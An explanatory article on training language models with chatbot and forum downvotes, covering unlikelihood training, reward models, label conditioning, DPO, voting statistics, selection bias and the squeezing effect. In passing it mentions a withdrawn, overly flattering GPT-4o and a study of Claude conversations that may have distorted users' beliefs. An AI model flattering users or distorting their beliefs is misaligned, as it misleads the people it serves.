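# Training Language Models on Downvotes: Negative Examples, Anti-Prompts and the Comparison with Ranked Preferences

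## Background: votes, negative examples and ranked preferences

Most chatbots put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beside each answer, and forums such as Reddit let readers vote posts up or down. Developers can use these votes to train language models, the programs that write a chatbot's answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a database command to delete inactive accounts. The chatbot suggests `DELETE FROM users`, which deletes every account because it lacks the condition `WHERE status = 'inactive'`. The user notices and clicks thumbs-down. The developer now has a prompt, an answer and one negative vote, and needs a way to use them to train the next version of the model to avoid such answers.

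The faulty command is an example from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They distinguish feedback that explains how to fix an answer, feedback that only points out the problem, and feedback that only signals that the model is wrong. A bare thumbs-down is the third kind. It doesn't identify the missing condition, and the user might equally have clicked because the answer was too long. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sorted failures from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant into ten types, and verbosity was the most common.

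The developer usually gets the surrounding text too. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that when a user votes on a ChatGPT answer, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* similarly says that when a user votes on an answer from the chatbot Claude, the company stores the conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID and may train models on it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the company withdrew an overly flattering version of its model, confirms that votes are used in training.

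Vote data consists of upvotes and downvotes, each attached to one text. A thumbs-down on a chatbot answer, for example, is a downvote. A negative example is a text that a developer uses in training to show what the model should not produce.

### Why a bad answer cannot simply join the training data

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

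$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The policy $\pi$, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Suppose that after `DELETE FROM users` the policy assigns 70% probability to `WHERE` and 20% to ending the command. Then one in five responses that reach this point will contain a command that deletes every account.

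Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce a loss, which for each token is $-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The only way to reduce this loss is to make the text more probable. When the bad answer ends the command early, the loss for that step is 1.61 if the model gives it a probability of 20% and 0.69 if the probability is 50%. A developer who adds the bad answer to the training set therefore makes the mistake more likely, and much of the added probability will be taken from `WHERE`. The formula has no term for the thumbs-down. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) write in *The CRINGE Loss* that standard training "treats all training data as positive examples".

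The same holds for the original training on huge collections of text. A post on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* gives the example that models tend to continue faulty Python code with more faulty code. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

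Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when failures get into fine-tuning data. Small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters shopped in a simulated online store, and each night the training program fine-tuned them on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Depending on the run, the judge was the store's true score, the model itself, or an interpretation of a simulated user's reaction. Several judges accepted failures, sometimes because the simulated user had politely thanked the assistant for trying. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts in the training data tended to produce worse final models (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering). The failures were identified by the benchmark's automatic score, not by a user's vote. The runs also differed in how many attempts each judge accepted, so the correlation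 doesn't isolate the effect of the failures, although Kongsilp found that the share of successful attempts in the data correlated more strongly with the outcome than the amount of data did.

The obvious precaution is to discard downvoted answers and fine-tune on the rest. This keeps the mistake out of the training data but makes no direct use of it. Unless one of the remaining texts covers database deletions, the 20% may well stay about the same.

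### Three uses of a downvote

A developer can lower the probability of downvoted text, train a reward model on the votes, or keep the text in the training data with a label that marks it as bad.

Lowering the probability means running fine-tuning in reverse. Unlikelihood training, one of the simplest versions, replaces the usual loss with $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the bad token. This loss shrinks as the token becomes less probable, from 0.22 at a probability of 20% to 0.01 at 1%. But the vote covers the whole answer. The correct command also begins with `DELETE FROM users`, so a training program that penalises every token will penalise those three words along with the omission. The vote also doesn't identify a better continuation. Adolphs and colleagues addressed this by contrasting each bad token with one of the model's own likely alternatives. Their paper mentions thumbs-down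 clicks on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 as one source of negative examples.

A reward model is a separate model, trained on human feedback, that scores responses. A vote-prediction model is a reward model that predicts whether a response will receive a given vote. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one at Meta on a million chatbot responses, each labelled 1 if the user had marked it with a heart and 0 if not. The zeros are not downvotes, since a good answer that drew no reaction received the same label as a terrible one.

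Once trained, such a model can score answers that nobody has voted on. The developer can generate several candidates and keep the best, or train the policy to earn higher scores. The predictions are far from perfect. On a test set split equally between answers that satisfied users and answers that dissatisfied them, Hong and colleagues' trained model judged 77.2% correctly, against 75.3% for the best of 26 general-purpose models. Its advantage came from identifying more of the bad answers, 72.4% against 61.5%.

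Labelling changes the training text but keeps the fine-tuning loss the same. The training program puts a "bad" mark before each downvoted answer and a "good" mark before each upvoted one, then fine-tunes the model on both. Training still raises the probability of the bad answer, but only after the "bad" mark, and the developer supplies the "good" mark when the model is in use. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *KTO* under the name conditional supervised fine-tuning. The label can also be a number. The blog post *trajectory conditioned sft for writing* describes fine-tuning on Reddit posts with the forum and vote score written above the text, so that a user can later ask for a post with a score of 500.

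The word "anti-prompt" has no settled meaning, which makes it a poor name for such a label. In Debian's *common.h*, a source file of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, an antiprompt is a string at which the program stops and asks the user for more input. SciSharp's *AntipromptProcessor* likewise checks whether the latest output ends with one of a list of strings that the programmer supplies. Neither use concerns bad text. Some people who generate images use the word for a description of what the picture should avoid, which is closer to the meaning needed here.

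In the sections that follow, an anti-prompt is a label, instruction or sample of bad text that the model is conditioned on (given as part of its input) so that the output can be steered away from it. Anti-prompts need not involve votes. For example, *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) contrasts a hand-assembled passage of racist, sexist and vulgar text with a positive one.

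### Ranked preference data

The best-known methods for training on human judgments use ranked preferences rather than votes. An annotator reads two or more responses to the same prompt and puts them in order. The simplest form of this data is a pairwise label, which records which of two responses is better. Han and colleagues used both votes and pairwise labels in one project. They trained a vote-prediction model on hearts from the public and a second reward model, for helpfulness, on pairwise labels from expert annotators. Chatbot users seldom produce pairwise labels on their own because, as Hong and colleagues observe, they typically see only one response at a time.

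A ranked pair shows only which response is better, so the losing response should not be confused with a downvoted one. If an annotator compares the command that deletes every account with another that deletes only the active accounts, one will win even though both are wrong. If both answers are excellent, one still has to lose. Adolphs and colleagues excluded ranked data from their experiments because a ranking does not establish that any of the responses is good.

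To turn pairwise labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$. If two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ have the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the probability that the first is preferred is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%.

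Nobody can observe $r^*$, so the developer trains a reward model $r_\phi$ to stand in for it, where $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi, D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of labelled pairs, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winner and loser in each pair, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. If the two responses score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when the annotator chose the other.

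Rewards of 12 and 11 would have given the same 73%, because only the difference counts. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a reward model trained this way provides no threshold above which an answer is acceptable. A vote is at least meant to judge an answer in absolute terms. But taking the difference between two rewards also removes any effect of the prompt that both responses share, and votes get no such correction. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to make chatbot characters more engaging, found that the ratio of positive to negative votes varied a great deal between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model trained to predict votes could therefore do well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the answer.

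### From pairwise labels to a trained policy

The next step is to train the policy to earn high scores, and a policy that chases scores without restraint will find responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

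$\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy generates. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

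Developers usually pursue this objective by reinforcement learning, which means generating responses, scoring them and updating the policy again and again. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). The objective has a known best solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Take two responses that the reference model considers equally likely, with rewards of 2 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ the best policy makes the better one about 7 times as likely as the other, and at $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 times.

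Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model:

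$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint is still built into the loss through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

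Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, most strongly on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate, an early sign that lowering the probability of text needs some kind of limit.

$Z(x)$ cancels only when there are two responses to the same prompt, and the user who clicked thumbs-down on the database command rated only one. Vote data is mostly unpaired, with each response labelled good or bad on its own and usually for a different prompt, so $Z(x)$ remains and the loss has no preferred response $y_w$ whose probability it can raise. KTO, from Ethayarajh and colleagues, is one method that addresses this problem.

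### A model's own answers and other people's text

Thumbs-downs on a chatbot and downvotes on Reddit are not interchangeable as training data, because the first rate text a model wrote and the second usually rate text a person wrote. If the policy would almost never produce a certain rude forum post, making that post even rarer changes little that a user will see. The faulty database command is different because a model is known to produce it.

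On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the model being trained. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that standard reinforcement learning generates this data continually, with the current model writing responses, a reward model scoring them, and the scores being used to update the model. DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs, ideally sampled from the reference model. When the pairs came from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the reference model on the winning responses to reduce the mismatch between that model and the source of the pairs.

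Chatbot votes start out close to on-policy but become less so as the model changes. By the time a developer has collected enough of them, the policy may be a newer model that no longer makes the old mistakes but makes others that nobody has voted on yet. A vote-prediction model can score the new answers, but its scores are guesses extrapolated from users' reactions to an older model. The case for using human-written text is strongest under the labelling approach, where a downvoted post can show the model what readers dislike whether or not the model would have written it.

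## How chatbot and forum votes are cast, and what they leave out

A developer receives a downvote only if two things happen: the user decides to vote, and the vote is negative. The probability of a downvote is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{downvote}) = P(\text{vote}) \times P(\text{negative} \mid \text{vote})$$

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports votes from a public tool that uses a language model to comment on research papers. Users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, or 2.5%. There were 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes, so 41% of the votes were negative, and about 1% of all the comments drew a downvote. This 1% isn't the share of comments that were bad, because it would double if users became twice as willing to vote, even if the comments stayed the same.

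### How often people vote

Published voting rates run from about one message in a thousand to about one in twenty. The lowest comes from the Meta AI chatbot, where Han and colleagues counted hearts, which users leave by pressing and holding a message. Hong and colleagues counted dislikes in the logs of a Chinese assistant whose users had opted in to a research programme. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined the logs of 372 Google developers who used Cider Chat, an internal coding assistant. The highest comes from BlenderBot 3. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed its public deployment between August and November 2022, when many visitors had probably come to try out a novelty.

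| Product | What the researchers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts per chatbot message | About 0.1% | Han and colleagues |
| Chinese assistant | Dislikes per session | 0.16% (65 in 40,000) | Hong and colleagues |
| Cider Chat | Thumbs up or down per turn | 0.6% (about 200 in 36,000) | Nam and colleagues |
| Paper-review tool | Votes per comment | 2.5% (690 in 27,587) | Nguyen and colleagues |
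| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs up or down per chatbot message | About 4.5% | Xu and colleagues |

The units differ, so the table supports only order-of-magnitude comparisons and can't be used to rank the products. For example, the Chinese assistant's rate is per session, and a session usually contains several messages, so its rate per message would be lower still.

Hearts are so rare that a model that predicted "no heart" for every Meta AI message would be right 99.9% of the time and useless. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearts in their training data from about 0.1% to 10%. This makes the model easier to train but inflates its predictions. The odds of a heart are 1 to 9 in the training data and 1 to 999 in real use, so the training odds are 111 times too high. If the model gives a message a 50% chance of a heart, the true chance is about 0.9%. The scores keep their order, which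 is enough for choosing between answers, but they must be corrected before they can be read as real probabilities.

The balance between up and down varies by product too. BlenderBot's votes split almost evenly, and 59% of the paper tool's were positive.

Written reactions are more often negative than positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) searched 148,715 multi-turn ChatGPT conversations for remarks such as "thank you" and "revise it", and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. In Cider Chat, an automatic classifier labeled about 7% of the developers' turns negative and 1% positive. Nam and colleagues suggest this is because users may need to complain or clarify to get a better answer, but usually don't need to give praise.

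The interface also affects the balance of positive and negative votes. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback. The others nearly always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail, and some did so on their websites but not on phones. So the paper tool's 59% and BlenderBot's even split don't establish that the paper tool's users were happier.

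### Silence is not approval

BlenderBot 3's messages that received no votes were about as likely to be good as its messages overall. Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge samples of the chatbot's messages, with three people judging each one. Of the unvoted messages, 17.5% were not rated good, compared with 16.9% of all messages. A developer short of data might want to count every answer without a downvote as acceptable, but in this case the lack of a vote was almost no evidence of quality.

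About 2.6 million messages received no vote, which implies that roughly 460,000 of them were poor. Users downvoted about 56,000 messages, of which the crowdworkers would have rejected about 29,000. By the crowdworkers' standard, users downvoted only around 6% of the bad messages. The crowdworkers weren't part of the conversations and may have misjudged some messages, but it would take a great many mistakes to explain so low a share.

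Other signs of dissatisfaction are much more common than votes. In the 40,000 sessions that produced 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues found 10,337 cases where a user repeated a request and 4,773 where a user rephrased one. Some of these users may have wanted a second version, but there were also 199 outright complaints, about three times the number of dislikes. Users also show dissatisfaction by leaving. In a separate sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded poorly to the complaint.

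Some people don't vote because it interrupts their work and rarely brings them anything in return. Others don't know that they can. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 78 had never given feedback through the interface. The most common reason, given by 35% of them, was that they were unaware of the option. Others may be unable to judge the answer. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, including what it calls verifiability. A person who asks about an unfamiliar drug interaction and gets a fluent, wrong reply has no reason to click thumbs-down.

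The interface is part of the reason users give so little feedback. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues had 20 people complete tasks with ChatGPT and with a redesigned interface that addressed the barriers to giving feedback. Participants gave more frequent and more useful feedback with the redesign.

### How selection bias can reverse a comparison

Low voting rates slow data collection, and the votes also suffer from selection bias, the distortion that arises because the people who vote and the responses that receive votes are not typical. This bias can make the worse of two kinds of answer look better, and collecting more votes in the same way does not remove it.

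Suppose a chatbot has two styles of answering the same questions, A and B, and shows each to 1,000 users. Style A satisfies 90% of its users and style B satisfies 80%. All votes are honest, but only 5% of unhappy users and 1% of happy users vote on style A, while 1% of unhappy users and 2% of happy users vote on style B.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Happy users | 900 | 800 |
| Unhappy users | 100 | 200 |
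| Upvotes | 9 | 16 |
| Downvotes | 5 | 2 |
| Negative share of votes | 36% | 11% |

Style B leaves twice as many people unhappy, yet its votes look far better. A model that learned from them would move towards B.

The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the share of satisfied users, and let $v_u$ and $v_h$ be the voting rates of unhappy and happy users. Then

$$\frac{\text{downvotes}}{\text{upvotes}} = \frac{1-s}{s} \times \frac{v_u}{v_h}$$

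The developer wants to know the first fraction. The second fraction measures the distortion, which is 5 for style A, whose unhappy users are five times as likely to vote as its happy ones, and 0.5 for style B.

To work out how many users were happy with each style, the developer needs to know how often its happy and unhappy users vote. For style A, dividing the five downvotes by 5% gives 100 unhappy users, and dividing the nine upvotes by 1% gives 900 happy ones, both correct. The logs don't contain these rates, because they don't record how users who didn't vote felt. The developer would have to ask a random sample of users, or have other people judge a random sample of conversations, as Xu and colleagues did. Collecting more votes, even from a million users for each style, would give the same 36% and 11% and make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Counting downvotes per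 answer shown, instead of per vote, would still make A look worse, at 0.5% against B's 0.2%.

The figures in this example are invented, but researchers who work with real votes take the problem seriously. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how people use Microsoft's Bing Copilot, drew one sample of about 100,000 conversations uniformly and another of 100,000 from conversations with at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It warned that selection bias in the second sample could be strong, used that sample only for its votes, and did most of its analysis on the first.

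In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to have used the thumbs, though the association was weak. Of the 400 respondents who had used them, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. This can't be taken as an estimate for all users, because the survey sought out people who gave feedback and they may have exaggerated. But it suggests that some people vote habitually, which would give their tastes extra weight in the data. Voting also varies with the subject of the conversation. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bond with the chatbot, and people often leave a heart as a friendly way to end a chat.

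The mix of votes can change over time even if users' standards don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, raises the possibility that as models improve, fewer votes concern basic failures, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the rated sample. A developer comparing this year's votes with last year's could then mistake a change in who voted for a change in the model.

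### What a downvote can mean

A downvote can mean that the answer was wrong, rude or slow to arrive, or that it was right and the user didn't like it. If one user clicks thumbs-down because a chatbot refused to forge a doctor's note, and another because it wrote a database command that would have deleted every account, the developer receives the same signal from both.

Nguyen and colleagues had a language model assign a likely reason to each of the 283 downvotes on the paper-review tool's comments, and checked a sample of the labels by hand. In 109 cases the tool had criticised something that wasn't a problem. Another 49 comments were trivial, 43 demanded detail that the paper could reasonably omit, and 18 resulted from errors in reading the file. But 63 of the downvoted comments, or 22%, made a correct point that the paper's author had dismissed, though the researchers add that some of these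 points were minor. A developer who trained against all 283 comments would still discourage a fair amount of valid criticism.

Han and colleagues observed that chat users tend not to react positively to refusals, including appropriate ones. Nam and colleagues point out that a programmer may be frustrated by a correct answer that they don't understand, or satisfied with one that contains a subtle mistake. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats badly written prompts and refusals as possible causes of negative written feedback, to be ruled out before blaming the quality of the answer.

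Asking users why they downvoted a message helps somewhat. BlenderBot 3 offered a short menu of reasons, and users chose "nonsensical" for about 47% of downvotes, "off topic" for 39%, "inappropriate" for 5% and "other" for 9%. These labels weren't equally informative. The crowdworkers considered 38% of the "off topic" messages good, compared with 53% of the "nonsensical" and 71% of the "other" ones. A developer with such a menu could reasonably give more weight to a downvote for "off topic" than to one for "other".

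It can also be unclear which text a vote is about. Suppose that early in a conversation the chatbot assumes "inactive" means no login for 30 days, while the user's company means a year. Four turns later, the chatbot writes a command that deletes accounts using the 30-day definition, and the user sees how many were deleted and clicks thumbs-down. The vote is attached to the command, which correctly applies the wrong definition. If the training program penalises only that last message, it will not penalise the earlier assumption that caused the deletions.

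Users disagree about what they are rating. Some of Frik and colleagues' participants thought the thumbs referred to the generated text and others thought they referred to the whole feature, even when only one piece of generated text was on the screen. *Who's in Charge?* treated each vote as a judgment on an entire conversation. Conversation length may matter too. In Cider Chat, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns and neutral ones about four, so the developer often has many earlier messages to search for the cause.

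A vote also reflects only what the user thought when casting it. A user may approve of some code today and discover tomorrow that it fails. When Cooper and Zafiroglu examined ChatGPT in 2023, users couldn't change their feedback after submitting it.

### Why the thumbs can miss serious harm

Downvotes may not work well for detecting dangerous or offensive answers, a study by Frik and colleagues suggests. They interviewed 13 people who buy or sell on eBay, asked them to imagine a problem with one of the site's AI features, and had them show on a prototype how they would tell the company. Participants readily chose the thumbs when the answer was merely unhelpful or irrelevant. But some of those whose problem seemed more serious, or technical, initially passed over the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot directly.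 This was especially likely if they took the thumbs for a simple vote and didn't expect a chance to explain.

A study of thirteen people with hypothetical problems can't establish how common this is. If real users behave the same way, though, the worst answers will be under-represented among the downvotes, and many of the complaints about them will be in another system. A developer who wants to train against harmful answers should therefore add those complaints to the votes, and should not take a low number of downvotes for harm as evidence that harm is rare.

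BlenderBot 3's figures fit this concern. Users flagged 0.1% of its messages as inappropriate, while the crowdworkers considered 1.1% inappropriate. The relative gap was much smaller for off-topic messages, which users flagged at 0.85% and the crowdworkers at 2.1%. Part of the difference comes from people who were deliberately provoking the chatbot and had little reason to complain when they succeeded. But even in conversations without much toxic content, users still flagged inappropriate messages at about a sixth of the crowdworkers' rate, compared with more than half for off-topic ones.

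Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 respondents who had sent OpenAI written comments why they last did so. Most wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the system, report a bug or suggest a feature. Concern about the social or ethical effects of an answer was the least common of the listed motives.

Users also fail to downvote some harms because they don't notice them. *Who's in Charge?* used an automatic classifier to find conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was still above average when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when the user had acted, or made a value judgment, under Claude's influence, and those transcripts often contained expressions of regret. This contrast makes sense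 because people can vote against a harm only once they have recognised it, though the study couldn't compare the ratings with what the same users would have given a different answer.

### Evidence that votes are still informative

Meta's data suggest that votes are worth collecting despite these many sources of error. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for the number of prompts each person had sent and several other factors. A rise of ten percentage points in the first-day thumbs-down ratio was associated with 7% lower odds of staying. The same rise in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the heart ratio with 8% higher odds.

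These effects are modest. For someone with an even chance of staying, 7% lower odds means a chance of about 48% instead of 50%. The effects also don't prove that bad answers drove people away, since someone who was never going to like chatbots might both vote down and leave. But if votes were random clicks, there would be no reason for all three effects to be in the expected direction.

The crowdworkers rated 90% of BlenderBot 3's upvoted messages good, 82.5% of the unvoted ones, and only about half of the downvoted ones. A downvoted message was therefore about three times as likely to be bad as an unvoted one (51% against about 17%), while 10% of upvoted messages were bad. A single downvote was much more informative than a single upvote in this dataset. But downvotes were also wrong about half the time by the crowdworkers' standard, which is a high error rate for a training method that treats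 every label as correct. Some of the errors come from deliberately false votes, and filtering can remove some of these.

### How forum votes differ

Forum votes have most of these problems and a few others. Forum readers often see a post's current score before they vote, whereas people who click thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer normally don't know what anyone else thought of it. A forum post's score can also determine how many people see it.

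Forums also differ in who may vote. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has long required 125 reputation points to downvote but only 15 to upvote, and it takes a point from anyone who downvotes an answer. Hacker News, a forum for technology news, lets users downvote comments only after they have earned enough points, and has no downvotes for submitted stories. On Reddit, any ordinary account can vote in either direction. A score of −3 on Stack Overflow therefore comes from established members, some of whom gave up reputation points to vote, while the same score on Reddit may come from three casual visitors. A developer who pools data from several forums should not assume that equal scores mean equal quality.

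Timing and position matter because people can't vote on what they don't see. In the ranking code that Reddit published while its software was open source, a post's place on the "hot" page depended on the logarithm of its net score and the time it was posted. The first ten net votes therefore raised a post as much as the next ninety, and a post needed ten times the net score to rank level with one submitted twelve and a half hours later. A good post that nobody noticed in its first hours could easily disappear. Gilbert (2013), in *Widespread Underprovision on Reddit*, found that the site had overlooked 52% of its most popular links the first time somebody submitted them. The link was the same each time, so its quality can't explain the difference. A score near zero often means only that few people voted.

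Net scores also hide disagreement. A comment with two upvotes and no downvotes has a score of 2, and so does a comment with 50 upvotes and 48 downvotes. The second could be a useful negative example for some purposes, but researchers can't tell it from the first in a dataset that contains only net scores.

Seeing the score also changes how people vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, demonstrated this with a five-month experiment on a social news site. They randomly gave 101,281 new comments an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. The site didn't sort comments by popularity, so a higher score didn't give a comment a better position. Even so, the first viewer of an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untreated comment. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher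 on average. On a site that does sort by score, the extra visibility could make the advantage larger.

The artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect. Readers tended to correct an undeserved low score with upvotes, and the comments finished with about the same ratings as the untreated ones. This helps keep final scores accurate, but it makes each vote harder to interpret, because an upvote may mean that a reader thought the comment was good or only that it didn't deserve to be at −1.

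Fixed cut-offs are the main danger for training. If a developer labels comments with a score of 10 or more as good and the rest as bad, two comments of equal quality can get opposite labels because one received an early upvote. Comparing replies to the same post removes some differences in audience and topic, which is one reason to turn forum scores into pairs, but it doesn't remove the advantage of an early upvote.

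## Lowering the probability of downvoted responses

A model can be trained on downvoted responses alone, but only if something else in the training limits how much the model changes. Running fine-tuning in reverse makes a downvoted response less probable, but the lost probability shifts to other responses, and the developer can't tell from a thumbs-down which ones should become more probable.

### Where the removed probability goes

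The scores that a model converts into probabilities are called logits. For simplicity, treat each whole response as a single choice with one logit $z_i$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The log-probability of a downvoted response $c$ is therefore $z_c - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its gradient with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_i} = \mathbb{1}[i=c] - p_i$$

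The symbol $\mathbb{1}[i=c]$ is 1 for the downvoted response and 0 for all others. To lower $\log p_c$, the training program moves each logit against this gradient with step size $\eta$. The logit of $c$ falls by $\eta(1-p_c)$, and every other logit rises by $\eta p_i$, so the other responses that were already most probable get the largest increases.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with A, B or C, and a user has downvoted C. With $\eta = 1$, the probabilities change as follows.

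| Response | Before | First change in logit | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.806 | 0.991 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.183 | 0.009 |
| C (downvoted) | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.011 | less than 0.00001 |

The first step takes more probability from B than from C, even though nobody objected to B. B's logit rose, but A's rose further, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. After five steps the model gives answer A almost every time. That is fine if A is a good answer, but nobody has voted on A either, so the votes don't show whether it is.

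The result depends heavily on how probable the downvoted response was to begin with. For a very small step, a response other than $c$ gains probability only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_c$$

With C downvoted, the right-hand side is 0.505, so A gains probability and B loses it. If the user had downvoted A instead, the right-hand side would be negative and both B and C would gain. A step of size 1 against A gives A 0.581, B 0.360 and C 0.059. Training against an answer that the model often gives spreads probability among the alternatives, while training against a rare one tends to concentrate it on the most likely answer. This is another reason to treat a thumbs-down on a chatbot's own answer differently from a downvote on a forum post that the model would almost never write.

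### The squeezing effect in trained models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this concentration the squeezing effect. For a simple classifier with a softmax output, they proved that the punished label always loses probability and that the most probable of the remaining labels always gains. The other labels usually lose probability, and they lose more when the model is already confident or when the punished label was already unlikely. Both conditions are common in language models, which typically give most tokens almost no probability.

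Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a less preferred response, so the negative examples came from ranked pairs, not downvotes. Training made the less preferred responses less probable, as intended, but it also lowered the probability of the preferred responses and of paraphrases of both. The probability moved to whichever token was already most likely at each position. The average log-probability of text made up of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a faster rise than ordinary fine-tuning produced for the responses it trained the models to imitate. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes start to repeat simple phrases after such training.

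Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before running DPO. This made the rejected responses more probable at the start, so lowering their probability later distorted the other probabilities less. Before DPO, the resulting model won about 47% of comparisons with one prepared in the usual way. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

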